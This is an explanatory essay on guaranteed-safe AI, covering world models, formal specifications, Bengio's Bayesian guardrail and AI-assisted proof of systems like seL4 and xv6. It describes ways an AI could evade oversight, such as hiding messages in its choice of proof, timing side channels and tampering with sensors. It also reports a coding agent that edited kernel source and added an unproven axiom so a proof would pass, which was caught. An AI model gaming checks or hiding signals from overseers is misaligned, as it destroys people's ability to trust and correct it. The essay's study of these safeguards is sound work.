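The next table extends the calculation. Its last column adds the lower limit missing from the specification: the medicines must also stay at or above 0 °C. Settings go to one decimal place, and −2 is the plant's maximum cooling setting.

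| Disturbance in the model | Warmest setting that passes for three hours | Settings that pass with the lower limit added |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | +0.5 | −1.1 to +0.5 |
| ±1 | 0 | −0.6 to 0 |
| ±2 | −1 | None |
| ±3 | −2 | None |
| ±4 | None | None |

At ±4 the gatekeeper rejects every schedule, so the AI system contributes nothing. The ±2 row shows why. After three hours, the model allows temperatures across a span of 12 degrees, but the medicines can tolerate a span of only 8, so no fixed schedule fits. The model is still sound, but on an ordinary day the gatekeeper would reject every setting from −1 to +0.5, even though all of them would keep the medicines safe. A sound model gives only a vacuous guarantee when the uncertainty it has to include is wider than the margin between safe and unsafe.

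Engineers can sometimes recover the margin by committing to a shorter schedule. With a range of ±2, the possible temperatures span 8 degrees after two hours, so a two-hour schedule passes at exactly one setting, −0.5. Engineers can also change the building to suit a simpler model. If they fit a door that closes itself, and add to the model that a disturbance above half a degree can occur in only one hour out of three, the warmest setting that passes for three hours rises from −1 to 0.

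Steve Omohundro relies on this in a comment on Ammann's post. He writes that engineers design systems so that they can be confident of their safety. His example is semiconductor specialists, whose design rules give strong guarantees that a chip will behave as they intend. He accepts that physical attacks are harder, because a proof then needs a model of the attacker that goes beyond today's common practice. Someone could wedge the self-closing door open, for example, and a range estimated from a year of ordinary days doesn't account for a person who wants to spoil the medicines.

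Redesign helps less when small uncertainties multiply. In the cold store, each hour adds the same amount to the range. If an uncertainty of 0.1 °C doubled every hour instead, it would exceed 12 °C after seven hours, and a sound model would soon have to allow almost any outcome. Ammann does not recommend the approach where chaotic dynamics dominate. She also considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out across a large group.

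That concession covers many of the open-ended settings Dickson had in mind. The two sides still disagree about cases where the whole system can't be modeled but the part that matters might be. They have argued most about DNA synthesis.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro discussed a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They wanted provable barriers at every stage. AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and machines that make DNA to order "would not operate without a proof of safety".

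Critics took this to mean that a computer would examine any sequence and prove it harmless. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof amounted to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody even knows what all the DNA in humans is. Dickson read the proposal much the same way, so he calculated what it would take to simulate a human body.

Omohundro replied, again in a comment on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. They had assumed a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and the proof would show that an AI system could not make the machine produce anything else. In another comment, Omohundro said that readers had the intended implication backwards. He was claiming that if a system really guarantees a property, there is a formal proof of it, and that writing out the proof has many benefits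 where practical. He was not claiming that formal methods can deliver any safety property someone might want.

The 2023 paper supports both readings. The phrase "provably safe for humans" sounds like a claim about biology, so the critics had good reason to take it that way. But the paper's main mechanism fits a permitted list well. Tegmark and Omohundro call it a provable contract, meaning secure hardware that checks a formal condition, such as a cryptographic signature, before a machine acts.

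With such a list, the proof needs almost no model of biology, because checking whether a sequence is on the list involves only the request. The rule that the cold store's setting never exceeds +0.5 can likewise be checked from the setting alone. Omohundro therefore avoids Dickson's objections about bodies and brains, but he gives up the guarantee about outcomes. The proof would show that the machine makes only approved sequences, but people would still rely on the board's judgment that those sequences are harmless.

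A list of approved DNA sequences also delays legitimate work, because new sequences are never on it. In a comment on the project list *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds challenged advocates to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a scientist who works on securing DNA synthesis. A committee could approve new sequences one by one, but then the committee would be doing the difficult part of deciding which ones are safe.

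Some advocates want to go beyond a list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, in automated medical research, a specification could limit how harmful a newly identified molecule might be, which requires a model of biology. Ammann argues that the model can be much smaller than Dickson supposes. A virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone, so the verifier only has to examine whether the virus can enter. It would model entry conservatively and reject any sequence for which it could not rule entry out. If this works, the model can leave out the 36 trillion cells, because proving that an infection cannot start does not require predicting the course of the illness.

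The drawback is again that the verifier refuses safe things. Ammann says her rule would block some helpful gene therapies, and that the ability to enter cells is too broad a criterion on its own because many useful medicines share it. She therefore proposes preparing a countermeasure for each potential threat and refusing only the sequences for which none can be found. She describes all this as too hard for current capabilities. She doesn't estimate how many harmless requests the rule would refuse, and without that figure we can't tell whether the guarantee would be vacuous.

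The argument also covers only infection. Dickson pointed out that a sequence could cause harm in other ways, each of which would need its own sound model. Ammann has shown that Dickson was wrong to assume that only a complete simulation would be enough, but not that the smaller model is feasible.

### A bet on a lock

A permitted list is useless if someone can bypass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted devices that detect tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys, with proofs that the devices would detect every physically possible attack. Two people have bet money on whether anyone can prove something similar about even a simple physical object.

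*Provably Safe AI*, written by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro in 2024, proposed fourteen projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that no one could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt the lock or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or when someone tried to pick it. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was recommending such projects, not predicting that they would happen. Goldhaber accepted and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

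Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not cover picking, or if nobody has made at least three matching copies. Goldhaber wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. If someone succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins. If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or if nobody credible tried to pick it, each man gives half his stake to charity. The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick it may study it beforehand. As of October 2026, the bet is still open.

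Goldhaber's acceptance shows only modest confidence. At those odds, ignoring the charity clause, he had reason to accept if he thought his chance of winning was better than one in eleven. A win for Hatfield-Dodds could also be hard to interpret, because he wins if nobody builds the lock. That would show that the project attracted too little effort, but not whether the lock was possible.

The discussion of the bet's terms showed that "picking" was hard to define. A commenter asked whether it would count if a custom-built device opened the lock in some unfamiliar way. Another replied that any definition would have unanticipated holes, and that finding a good one was a large part of the task. The two bettors left such disputes to the staff of the discussion forum LessWrong. The mechanics of a lock are simple compared with biology, but a sound model also has to include everything a burglar might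 try.

### Learning the model from data

When nobody can write the world model by hand, a computer might learn it from data, but the learned model could be confidently wrong about situations missing from that data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to limit this risk by keeping many theories of the world and judging each action by a pessimistic one.

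Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom has the correct view, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, it may miss a danger that only the correct member sees. If it always follows its most worried member, it never underestimates the risk, but it may hardly ever act. As a compromise, they consider only theories that are plausible enough. They measure plausibility with Bayesian statistics, in which each theory starts with a prior probability that rises or falls according to how well the theory predicted the observations. The updated probability is called the posterior.

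Suppose there are three theories about the cold store. After a year of readings, the posterior is 90 per cent for the theory that disturbances are always small, 9 per cent for the theory that someone sometimes leaves the door open, and 1 per cent for the theory that the door seal is failing. The probability that a proposed schedule breaks the temperature limit is zero if disturbances are always small, 5 per cent if someone sometimes leaves the door open, and 40 per cent if the seal is failing. The average, weighted by the posterior, is 0.85 per cent.

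The paper's main bound replaces that average with the highest risk under any theory it keeps. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the open-door theory, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, and drops the failing-seal theory, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The risk estimate is then 5 per cent. With α = 0.005, it also keeps the failing-seal theory, and the estimate rises to 40 per cent.

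Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk. The proof uses an earlier result that, although misleading observations can lower the posterior of the true theory, the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is larger than α, so the true theory stays in the set. In the cold store, if the three theories began with equal priors, the guarantee would hold with probability at least 85 per cent for α = 0.05 and at least 98.5 per cent for α = 0.005.

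A simpler bound in the same paper does not use α. It is the largest product of posterior and harm probability among all the theories, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. This bound can easily exceed 1, which makes it vacuous. With a thousand theories given equal priors and δ at 1 per cent, the divisor is 0.00001, so a theory with a posterior of 50 per cent and a harm probability of 0.1 per cent would push the bound to at least 50.

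Another result applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed process. The true theory then eventually becomes and remains the most probable. From that point, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability assigns at least as high a probability to harm as the true theory does, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger. The theorem gives no estimate of how much data this takes, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent data unrealistic. An AI system that acts on the world also changes what it observes next.

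All of these bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates. If no candidate allowed for open doors, the posterior could settle on the theory that best fit the readings, and that theory could be badly wrong about the risk. Adding more theories makes this less likely but lowers the prior probability of each one. With a thousand equally likely theories and 99 per cent assurance, α must be below 0.00001, so theories that the data have almost ruled out can still block an action. As in the cold-store example, a model that allows for more possibilities permits fewer actions.

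Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward. The average reward for each action depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities. If a reward went above a threshold, an explosion ended the game, so the actions with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. The agent knew the rules, and the true theory was always among its candidates, so this was close to a best case for the assumptions.

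The experiment compared several guardrails over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds. Each guardrail blocked an action when it estimated that the risk exceeded a chosen limit. With α close to 0, where the theorem gives the most assurance, the guardrail based on the theorem blocked almost every action even when the limit was generous, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with lower reward and more deaths. The averaging guardrail had no deaths when the limit was strict.

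One toy game is not enough to tell how the method would perform elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues present it as a first step. But its result is what we would expect from the mathematics. They list controlling overcaution first among their six open problems and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

Another open problem is that nobody can calculate the posteriors exactly for realistic models, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them. The guarantee would then depend on the networks' errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit those errors. The bound does not yet correct for this.

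An agent might also interfere with the evidence. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the sensors record harm. They make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the sensors, after which the data fit the second theory better. Bengio and colleagues point out that, if α is small enough, both theories are likely to remain in the set until the first act of tampering. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail could block that first attempt.

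The paper treats harm as a yes-or-no variable to which each theory can assign a probability. Developers would not need to write a formal rule for harm, but they would need a source of data that carries information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work. They also leave open how to turn a safety requirement in ordinary language into a yes-or-no variable.

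## Can safety be written as a formal specification?

Even with a good world model, someone has to write down what counts as safe, which is harder than the cold store example suggests. The operators want the medicines to stay usable, but a formula that sets upper and lower temperature limits doesn't guarantee this. Some vaccines lose strength in bright light, and a box kept at the right temperature can still be stolen. The formula is also too strict in places, since many medicines would survive ten minutes at 8.5 °C.

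*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this difference the intent-specification gap. Critics fear that the gap would bring back familiar problems such as Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. A person who sets a timer by hand will rarely choose a schedule that obeys the rule but spoils the stock. An AI system that searches thousands of schedules for the cheapest one that passes is much more likely to find such a schedule, and the certificate will be valid even though the stock spoils.

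### Three possibilities

*High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, an essay from 2021 on whether specialists in the subject should work on AI safety, distinguishes three possible futures:

- Someone writes down what safe AI is, and someone finds a way to compute it.
- Someone writes it down in mathematics or philosophy, but nobody can turn it into anything a computer can evaluate.
- Nobody ever writes it down.

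Formal verification needs computable definitions. The essay leaves open whether the line between computable and uncomputable definitions is sharp, because it may only reflect the tools available. But hardly anyone will use a definition that takes ten times as much engineering effort.

The essay also examines an attempt to define the whole of safety. In his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. The essay treats this as a candidate specification but finds it far from mathematically precise. Russell sketches a future theorem under which the machine's behaviour would be "very close in value" to the best possible "with very high probability", but someone would have to put numbers on both phrases.

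Parts of safety can be formally specified even if the whole cannot. For example, a bank's developers can prove that its website leaks no information while checking a password, without proving anything about the rest of the site. But Greg Anderson, a researcher in the field quoted in the essay, warns that formal verification gives people a lot of confidence, and that they may believe a system is safer than it is if the specification leaves out some possible harms.

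### The open-world objection

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, as saying that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He was commenting on a proposal for self-driving cars. A car's software can estimate its uncertainty well for the kinds of situation in its training data. But to act cautiously around something new, it must first detect that the thing is new, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that its internal representation distinguishes unfamiliar things from familiar ones. His examples included toddlers, kangaroos and the new personal vehicles that companies keep bringing to market.

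The objection applies to specifications as well as world models, because engineers write both using the same variables. If temperature is the only variable in the cold store's model, the specification cannot limit vibration. A new medicine that vibration destroys could then spoil even if the store met the specification.

The car proposal's proponent agreed with Dietterich about open worlds in general but had a narrower aim, designing cars that do not cause accidents. Likewise, proving that code has no known technical flaw is useful even though a con man can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he instead recommends detecting anomalies and near misses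 and continually redesigning the system. This resembles the runtime monitor in the guaranteed-safe proposals but does not depend on a proof.

In his 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson uses the example of misinformation. A developer who wants to prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone can't tell whose minds to model, because the reader might post the answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The developer would also have to define misinformation, which is difficult because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. Even a perfect prediction of what each reader will believe would not settle whether a true but misleading statement counts as misinformation.

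### Four replies and what they concede

Ammann first replies that a specification does not have to capture human values. It can define the states that a system must not enter in one setting and leave performance to a separate requirement. Engineers call the combined task a reach-avoid problem. In the cold store, the system should reach a low electricity bill while avoiding temperatures below 0 °C or above 8 °C.

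Writing a formal specification works best where people have already agreed on what they want. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, have used AI to translate the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, from which a tool generates provably correct code for reading the data. AI agents, which act through other software, are a harder case. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes the way people program them as "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified". It proposes that developers check the parts with a definite structure, such as plans, configuration files and descriptions of the tools an agent may use, before deployment.

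Ammann concedes that the approach is no route to safe chatbots, so she excludes Dickson's example instead of answering it. This is a large concession, because most people encounter AI as chatbots. Dietterich's objection also still applies wherever people do not yet know all the states they should forbid.

Another reply concerns harm that would happen anyway. Some patients in a clinical trial will fall ill however well an AI system plans it, so a fixed limit on illness could rule out every plan. In the 2026 version of ARIA's plan, Ammann suggests specifications that cap the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning compared with what would have happened if the AI system had not acted.

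Someone then has to define "nothing". If it means leaving the old timer in place, and the timer spoils the stock in 0.5 per cent of weeks, then a specification that lets the AI system add at most 0.1 of a percentage point is demanding. If it means switching the plant off, the stock is certain to spoil, so any schedule meets the specification. Small permitted increases also accumulate, and 52 weekly schedules could together add up to about 5 percentage points to the risk over a year. The engineers also still have to define harm, because the comparison only changes how much of it they allow.

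AI could also help find gaps in a draft specification. Ammann wants narrow AI systems to generate surprising consequences of a specification for people to look at. The cold store's original specification had only the upper limit, so such a system might show that it allows eight hours at a setting of −2, which leaves the store at about −11 °C on a calm night. A commenter on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* who builds testing tools thought that writing down properties was worthwhile even without proofs, because a computer can then search for violations.

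The search helps only if a person recognises the result as bad. An engineer who didn't know that freezing ruins some medicines would see nothing wrong with −11 °C. Ammann does not want to leave the whole job to AI either, because the AI could make mistakes or possibly deceive people deliberately. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so she is funding tools that help people audit both.

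Her last reply is that a formal specification is at least public, so regulators, competitors and critics can read it and object. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles whose effect on its behaviour is unclear. ARIA's plan also includes research on combining the preferences of the people a system affects, aiming for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But few members of the public can read temporal logic, and Ammann concedes that openness alone cannot close the gap.

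She adds that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap. That is true, but some depend less on the specification. A red-teamer can notice a harm that nobody anticipated, whereas a verifier checks only what the specification covers.

### When the harm is influence

The hardest thing to specify may be an AI system's influence on the people who read its output. Ammann lists the ability to model and exploit human psychology as one reason it may become unsafe to interact directly with very capable systems. Under her proposal nobody chats with such a system, but people still read its designs and schedules. A commenter asked her how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

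Her post contains neither. It relies instead on the uniqueness requirement, which limits the AI system to one bit per question.

For this to work, people have to pose questions with a single right answer, usually by asking for the best of something and adding a rule for ties. That was easy for the warmest safe setting in the cold store, but it is much harder for software. For example, no general method can prove that a program is the shortest one that does the job. People must also not read the certificate. The cold store's checker accepts more than one certificate for the same schedule, so an AI system could hide a message in its choice of proof.

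Another commenter worked out that the proposal assumes no message shorter than some number of bits, N, can manipulate a person. If each use conveys at most one bit, people are safe as long as they use the system fewer than N times. This is a sound overapproximation if N is right, and it needs no theory of persuasion, but nobody knows N. The commenter thought N would have to depend on how quickly the bits arrive, because a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand in a year. One suggestion for measuring N, perhaps not a serious one, was to test messages on volunteers and then kill or freeze the volunteers.

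Over a year, a system asked one question an hour can convey up to 8,760 bits, about as much as 1,100 characters of text. But it can send them only by choosing which questions to decline, and people would probably notice if it refused half of them.

The same commenter pointed to side channels, which leak information by routes other than the answer itself. An AI system might answer some questions faster than others or use more energy on them. If it could delay its answer by any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, or decline to answer, it would have 61 choices, which is almost six bits instead of one. A gatekeeper that released every answer at a fixed time would close the timing channel. Researchers who study the system's internal workings open another channel, because the system may be able to shape the signals they read. An AI system could also affect people's minds physically, for example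 through a drug, and ruling that out would need separate proofs.

The commenter who had asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify if the proposal amounts to using AI only where people can prove an answer both correct and unique. The reply about bits did not include an estimate. Optimal schedules and yes-or-no questions in mathematics fit well, but essays, most engineering designs and advice do not, because many different answers would be acceptable. The looser version, which caps the number of possible answers, would admit some of this work.

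A question with only one correct answer can still be badly worded. The AI system cannot choose the content of the answer, so the wording of the question determines it, and bad wording can make the provably correct answer a harmful one.

### How often specifications miss the intent

Most of the evidence on such mistakes comes from software. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A language model will typically return 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted every repeated number removed would expect 1, 3, 4. A formula can make clear which reading the code follows, but only the user can confirm that it is the right one. For this reason, Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, considers checking specifications the central bottleneck.

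Experts make mistakes with specifications too. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. An automated check found this error and others that the reviewers had missed. Experts can also leave out something their own code does. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), the specification for IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so.

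The number of errors found in formal specifications can depend heavily on the audit method. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tested the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, two collections of programming problems that score other answers against those specifications. Within a day, automatic tests on one laptop found 13 defects among VERINA's 189 specifications and 18 among CLEVER's 161. A slower method raised VERINA's total to 16. A month later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reported an audit using AI agents that found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of CLEVER's entries, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted the findings one by one. Automatic tests are therefore useful, but on CLEVER they found fewer than a quarter as many errors as the agents did.

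A smaller check is relevant to the fear about Goodhart's law. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether language models can write code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. Researchers read a small random sample of the successes and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated from their source. Where a specification was weak, some models gave a trivial solution, which was correct under the task's rules.

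Models that write specifications themselves have a further weakness. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program without telling them whether the program was correct. Because 903 of the programs were incorrect, verifying them against faithful specifications should have failed.

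| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Faithful to the requirement | Accepted the faulty program by copying its error | Accepted it by being too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 36 | 33 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. The errors in the last two columns matter most for safety, because they led the verifier to approve a faulty program. This happened with about 11 per cent of the valid specifications, more often because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification than because the specification was too weak. Withholding the code would prevent copying, but when the models worked without it, the verifier passed only 9 per cent of the specifications for correct programs, compared with 23 per cent when the models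 saw only the code. Several rounds of revision raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25 to 29 per cent, though GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse.

These figures are probably somewhat pessimistic. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, and their method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. If all of those were faithful, GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications would be about 60 per cent instead of 26. Faulty test software can also inflate failure counts. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined 469 recorded failures of model-written specifications and found that 357 carried errors from the test software.

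Failed proofs also expose some errors in specifications. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a model that had to specify "return the first of the longest strings". Its formula compiled but accidentally ruled out lists in which the longest string appears twice. No program could satisfy it for the list "a", "a", so every proof attempt would fail and someone would investigate. *Vero* (2026) reports that human reviewers can miss errors of this type, which are then found when an AI agent attempts the impossible proof. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models often wrote specifications that did not compile or were not sufficient for a proof, but only a small fraction contradicted themselves.

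A specification that is too weak gives no such warning, since everything passes. *DafnyCert* treats a specification as weak if two programs both satisfy it but return different outputs for the same input. This test suits tasks with one right answer, like those Ammann's uniqueness requirement would allow. Most safety specifications would fail it because they are meant to allow more than one answer. The cold store's limits, for example, are supposed to permit many settings, so two different schedules can both pass without the limits being too weak.

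Ordinary tests can catch errors in a specification that a verifier misses. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a study of 110 programs, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak or too strict, and the verifier still accepted the code. Testing the specifications on known examples exposed nearly all of these errors, and a few examples that were supposed to fail exposed the rest.

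A specification for a power grid would get far more scrutiny than one entry in a benchmark, and engineers could reuse it for years, so its error rate should be lower. They could also test it against past blackouts. For harms that have never happened, reviewers would have to invent test cases.

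## Can proofs be produced for systems large enough to matter?

A sound world model and a good specification are useless unless someone can also find the proofs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can do this for the AI models themselves. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, his first reason is that model weights, the numbers inside a trained neural network, are "completely intractable to reason about". He knows the tools well, having maintained Hypothesis, a Python testing library that about a million developers use. He says that even a very small model, with a few billion weights, is far larger than anything verification software can usefully handle.

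Rounding adds to the difficulty. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, because the computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly. A proof that treats a network's numbers as real numbers describes a slightly different network, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks its conclusions would be irrelevant to the real one. It is also hard to say what to prove about the weights. One could prove that the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words lie between 0 and 1, but that would not address a safety concern.

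Nora Ammann replied that the guarantee does not concern the weights, and this is true of the cold store. Its certificate consisted of three temperatures, and the checker would have handled them the same way whether the AI system had ten weights or ten trillion. Only the output, the world model and the specification have to stay small enough to reason about. A three-hour schedule is easily small enough, but if the output is a program, someone has to verify the whole program, and size becomes a problem again.

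The reply also works only if the network's output reaches the world through a checkpoint, in a form the verifier can read. Max Tegmark takes this furthest in *Provably Safe AI*. As in his 2023 paper with Steve Omohundro, he wants networks to write out what they have learned as verified software. If Yoshua Bengio found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to code it and then verify the code, rather than have him steer the rocket. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can write out a larger share of their knowledge this way, but he offers no measurement of that share. If Hatfield-Dodds is right that such software cannot compete with machine learning everywhere, some networks would still run unverified, and someone would have to manage their risks.

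### What people proved by hand

Most of the evidence about large proofs comes from operating systems and compilers. seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and its proof about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. The team spent another nine person-years on its proof tools.

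In return, the team proved that the code does what its specification requires and enforces its access controls, and that the compiled program keeps the meaning of the C code. The speed penalty is small. Passing a message takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel.

CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, has 42,000 lines of code and proof and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it took less work than a verified microkernel. Compiler correctness is easy to state, because the output program must behave like the input program, but nobody can state concisely what a correct microkernel does. A compiler also works in separate passes, each of which can have its own proof.

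seL4 and CompCert persuaded DARPA, the American military's research agency, to fund HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. It began by giving a Red Team of professional penetration testers six weeks with the ordinary versions of the vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every one. On a small quadcopter, for example, they connected during a flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew it themselves.

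The researchers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, and the Red Team was to test the vehicles again after each one. In the first phase they gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, much of it in a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. The Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, but could not break in.

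For a harder second phase, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, where it separated the critical software from a partition running ordinary, unverified Linux. The Red Team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. During a flight, they destroyed the camera software running there, but they couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In the third phase, a verified monitor overrode the other software whenever the helicopter was about to leave a permitted area, even when a maintenance worker had loaded malware or a camera had arrived with malware already installed.

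This is stronger evidence than a clean test alone, because the same kind of test had previously found serious flaws in all the vehicles. The setup also resembles the guaranteed-safe design, with an untrusted component inside a boundary and a trusted monitor that can take over. But physical attacks were out of scope, the researchers assumed the hardware worked correctly, and the proofs did not prevent radio jamming. Keeping a helicopter inside an area also requires only a very small world model.

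CompCert shows how such assumptions can fail. In 2011 John Regehr, who studies programming languages, reported 325 bugs that his random testing tool had found in C compilers, including some in CompCert's unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Over six years of processor time, the tool found no errors in CompCert's verified middle of the kind it found in every other compiler.

Fisher and colleagues concluded that nobody should verify existing software, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. They also thought that verifying all software to seL4's standard was far beyond current capabilities and would probably remain so.

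### How AI has changed the cost

Tegmark supports his proposal with results from *A benchmark for vericoding*, which he co-wrote. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks and were eligible for the experiments. They are written in Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny's verifier finds many proof steps by itself, and Verus does something similar for Rust programs. In Lean, a proof assistant, the model has to supply much more of the argument.

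A model received a specification and returned code and a proof. If the checker rejected them, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually for five attempts in total. A separate script looked for known ways to cheat, such as a command that tells the checker to skip a step.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
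| Rust, with Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The success rates in Tegmark's talk, 82, 44 and 27 per cent, come from the middle column. They count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so someone using only one model would have done noticeably worse. Tegmark also said that success on an easier task, proving an existing program correct, rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 68 per cent was the best single model's rate in June 2024, but the 96 per cent is for all the models together. The best single model reached 89 per cent, which is still rapid progress.

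The tasks were also small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines for a solution, and models succeeded less often as solutions got longer. So in 2025 the benchmark supported the claim that AI could verify short functions. Results on real systems were worse. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models proved 38 per cent of a sample of theorems from FSCQ, a verified file system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave two general models a theorem from the seL4 project. Both identified its source, but neither produced a valid proof after about a minute of reasoning.

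Proofs of whole systems appeared later in 2026. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT students modify in their coursework. Using Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, they went from idea to finished theorem in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. Xv6 was not designed for verification, and Fisher and colleagues had advised against trying to verify such systems.

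Their main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If someone types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. This holds for every way eight processor cores can interleave their work, even if the power fails at any moment. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One came to light when the proof got stuck on code that looks up file names. The kernel let programs follow the ".." entry of a deleted directory, which could crash it. In another case, an agent could not prove a claim about creating new files. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would go through, and on another it added the claim as an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the first attempt because the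 agent was not allowed to change the official source, and the second because an automatic report lists every axiom the final theorem relies on. These checks mattered because a real bug elsewhere in the kernel made the claim unprovable.

The second large project moved existing proofs from one proof assistant to another. CompCert's proofs use Rocq, an older assistant formerly called Coq. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ported the compiler's verified core to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many AI agents in parallel. The agents finished all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them gave technical direction.

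| Project | Size | Lines of proof | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 10,000 lines of C | 480,000 | 11 person-years for the proof |
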